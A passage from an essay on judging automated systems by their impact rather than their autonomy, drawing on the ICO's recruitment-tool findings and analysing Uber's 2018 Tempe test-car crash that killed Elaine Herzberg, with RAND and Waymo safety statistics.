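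When impact is the organising concept, autonomy still matters, but only as evidence about impact. All else being equal, a program that decides alone is more likely to harm people than one that advises a careful officer, so an assessor should take autonomy into account. Other evidence can outweigh it, as with a lamp that switches itself on at dusk, which is fully automatic but almost harmless.

The evidence can also mislead. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that most employers it looked at regarded their recruitment tools as decision support and believed that their staff were meaningfully involved. But it found evidence that the tools were making the decisions in practice. An employer in that position would honestly give the wrong answer about its tool's role.

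Someone who cares about impact can replace the box with the share of planted errors that officers catch, and score the program without defining autonomy. If officers catch almost none, the program has nearly the impact of one that decides alone and should get the same score. If they catch most of them, the department can fairly claim a lower score.

### The impact of the Tempe test cars

Many of the factors in Herzberg's death, in Brey's sense of "factor", were not agents. The NTSB described brick paths across the planted strip in the middle of North Mill Avenue, where signs directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The paths looked like a place to walk, so they were an accidental negative factor that worked through people's behaviour. Uber's braking delay was also accidental in Brey's sense, because Uber intended the delay but not the harm. Volvo's automatic braking would have been an intentional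 positive factor if Uber had not switched it off. A city engineer can act on a list like this regardless of what a court decides about the operator.

Herzberg died and could not benefit from anything that followed, but other people might have. Traffic crashes killed more than 36,000 people in the United States in 2018, and supporters of self-driving cars expect the cars to prevent many such deaths. Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated in 2017 that in most scenarios, introducing the cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers would save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Researchers at Waymo, another developer, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Waymo was assessing its own cars, but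 the difference is large.

In 2018 nobody could have known how safe Uber's cars would become. Kalra and Paddock had calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Uber's cars had driven a small fraction of that. One death in so few miles also proves little about the long-run rate, so the crash is weak evidence that self-driving cars do more harm than good.

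Uber also can't weigh the lives that such cars may save against Herzberg's unless it shows that saving them depended on testing the way it did on North Mill Avenue. The fair comparison is with the same test with a second person in the car, supervisors who watched the videos, and software that warned the operator at once. Uber would have learned nearly as much about driving from that test, though it would have paid more in wages and had a few false alarms. Compared with that, the way Uber actually tested put everyone who crossed the road at greater risk and gained very little for future passengers.
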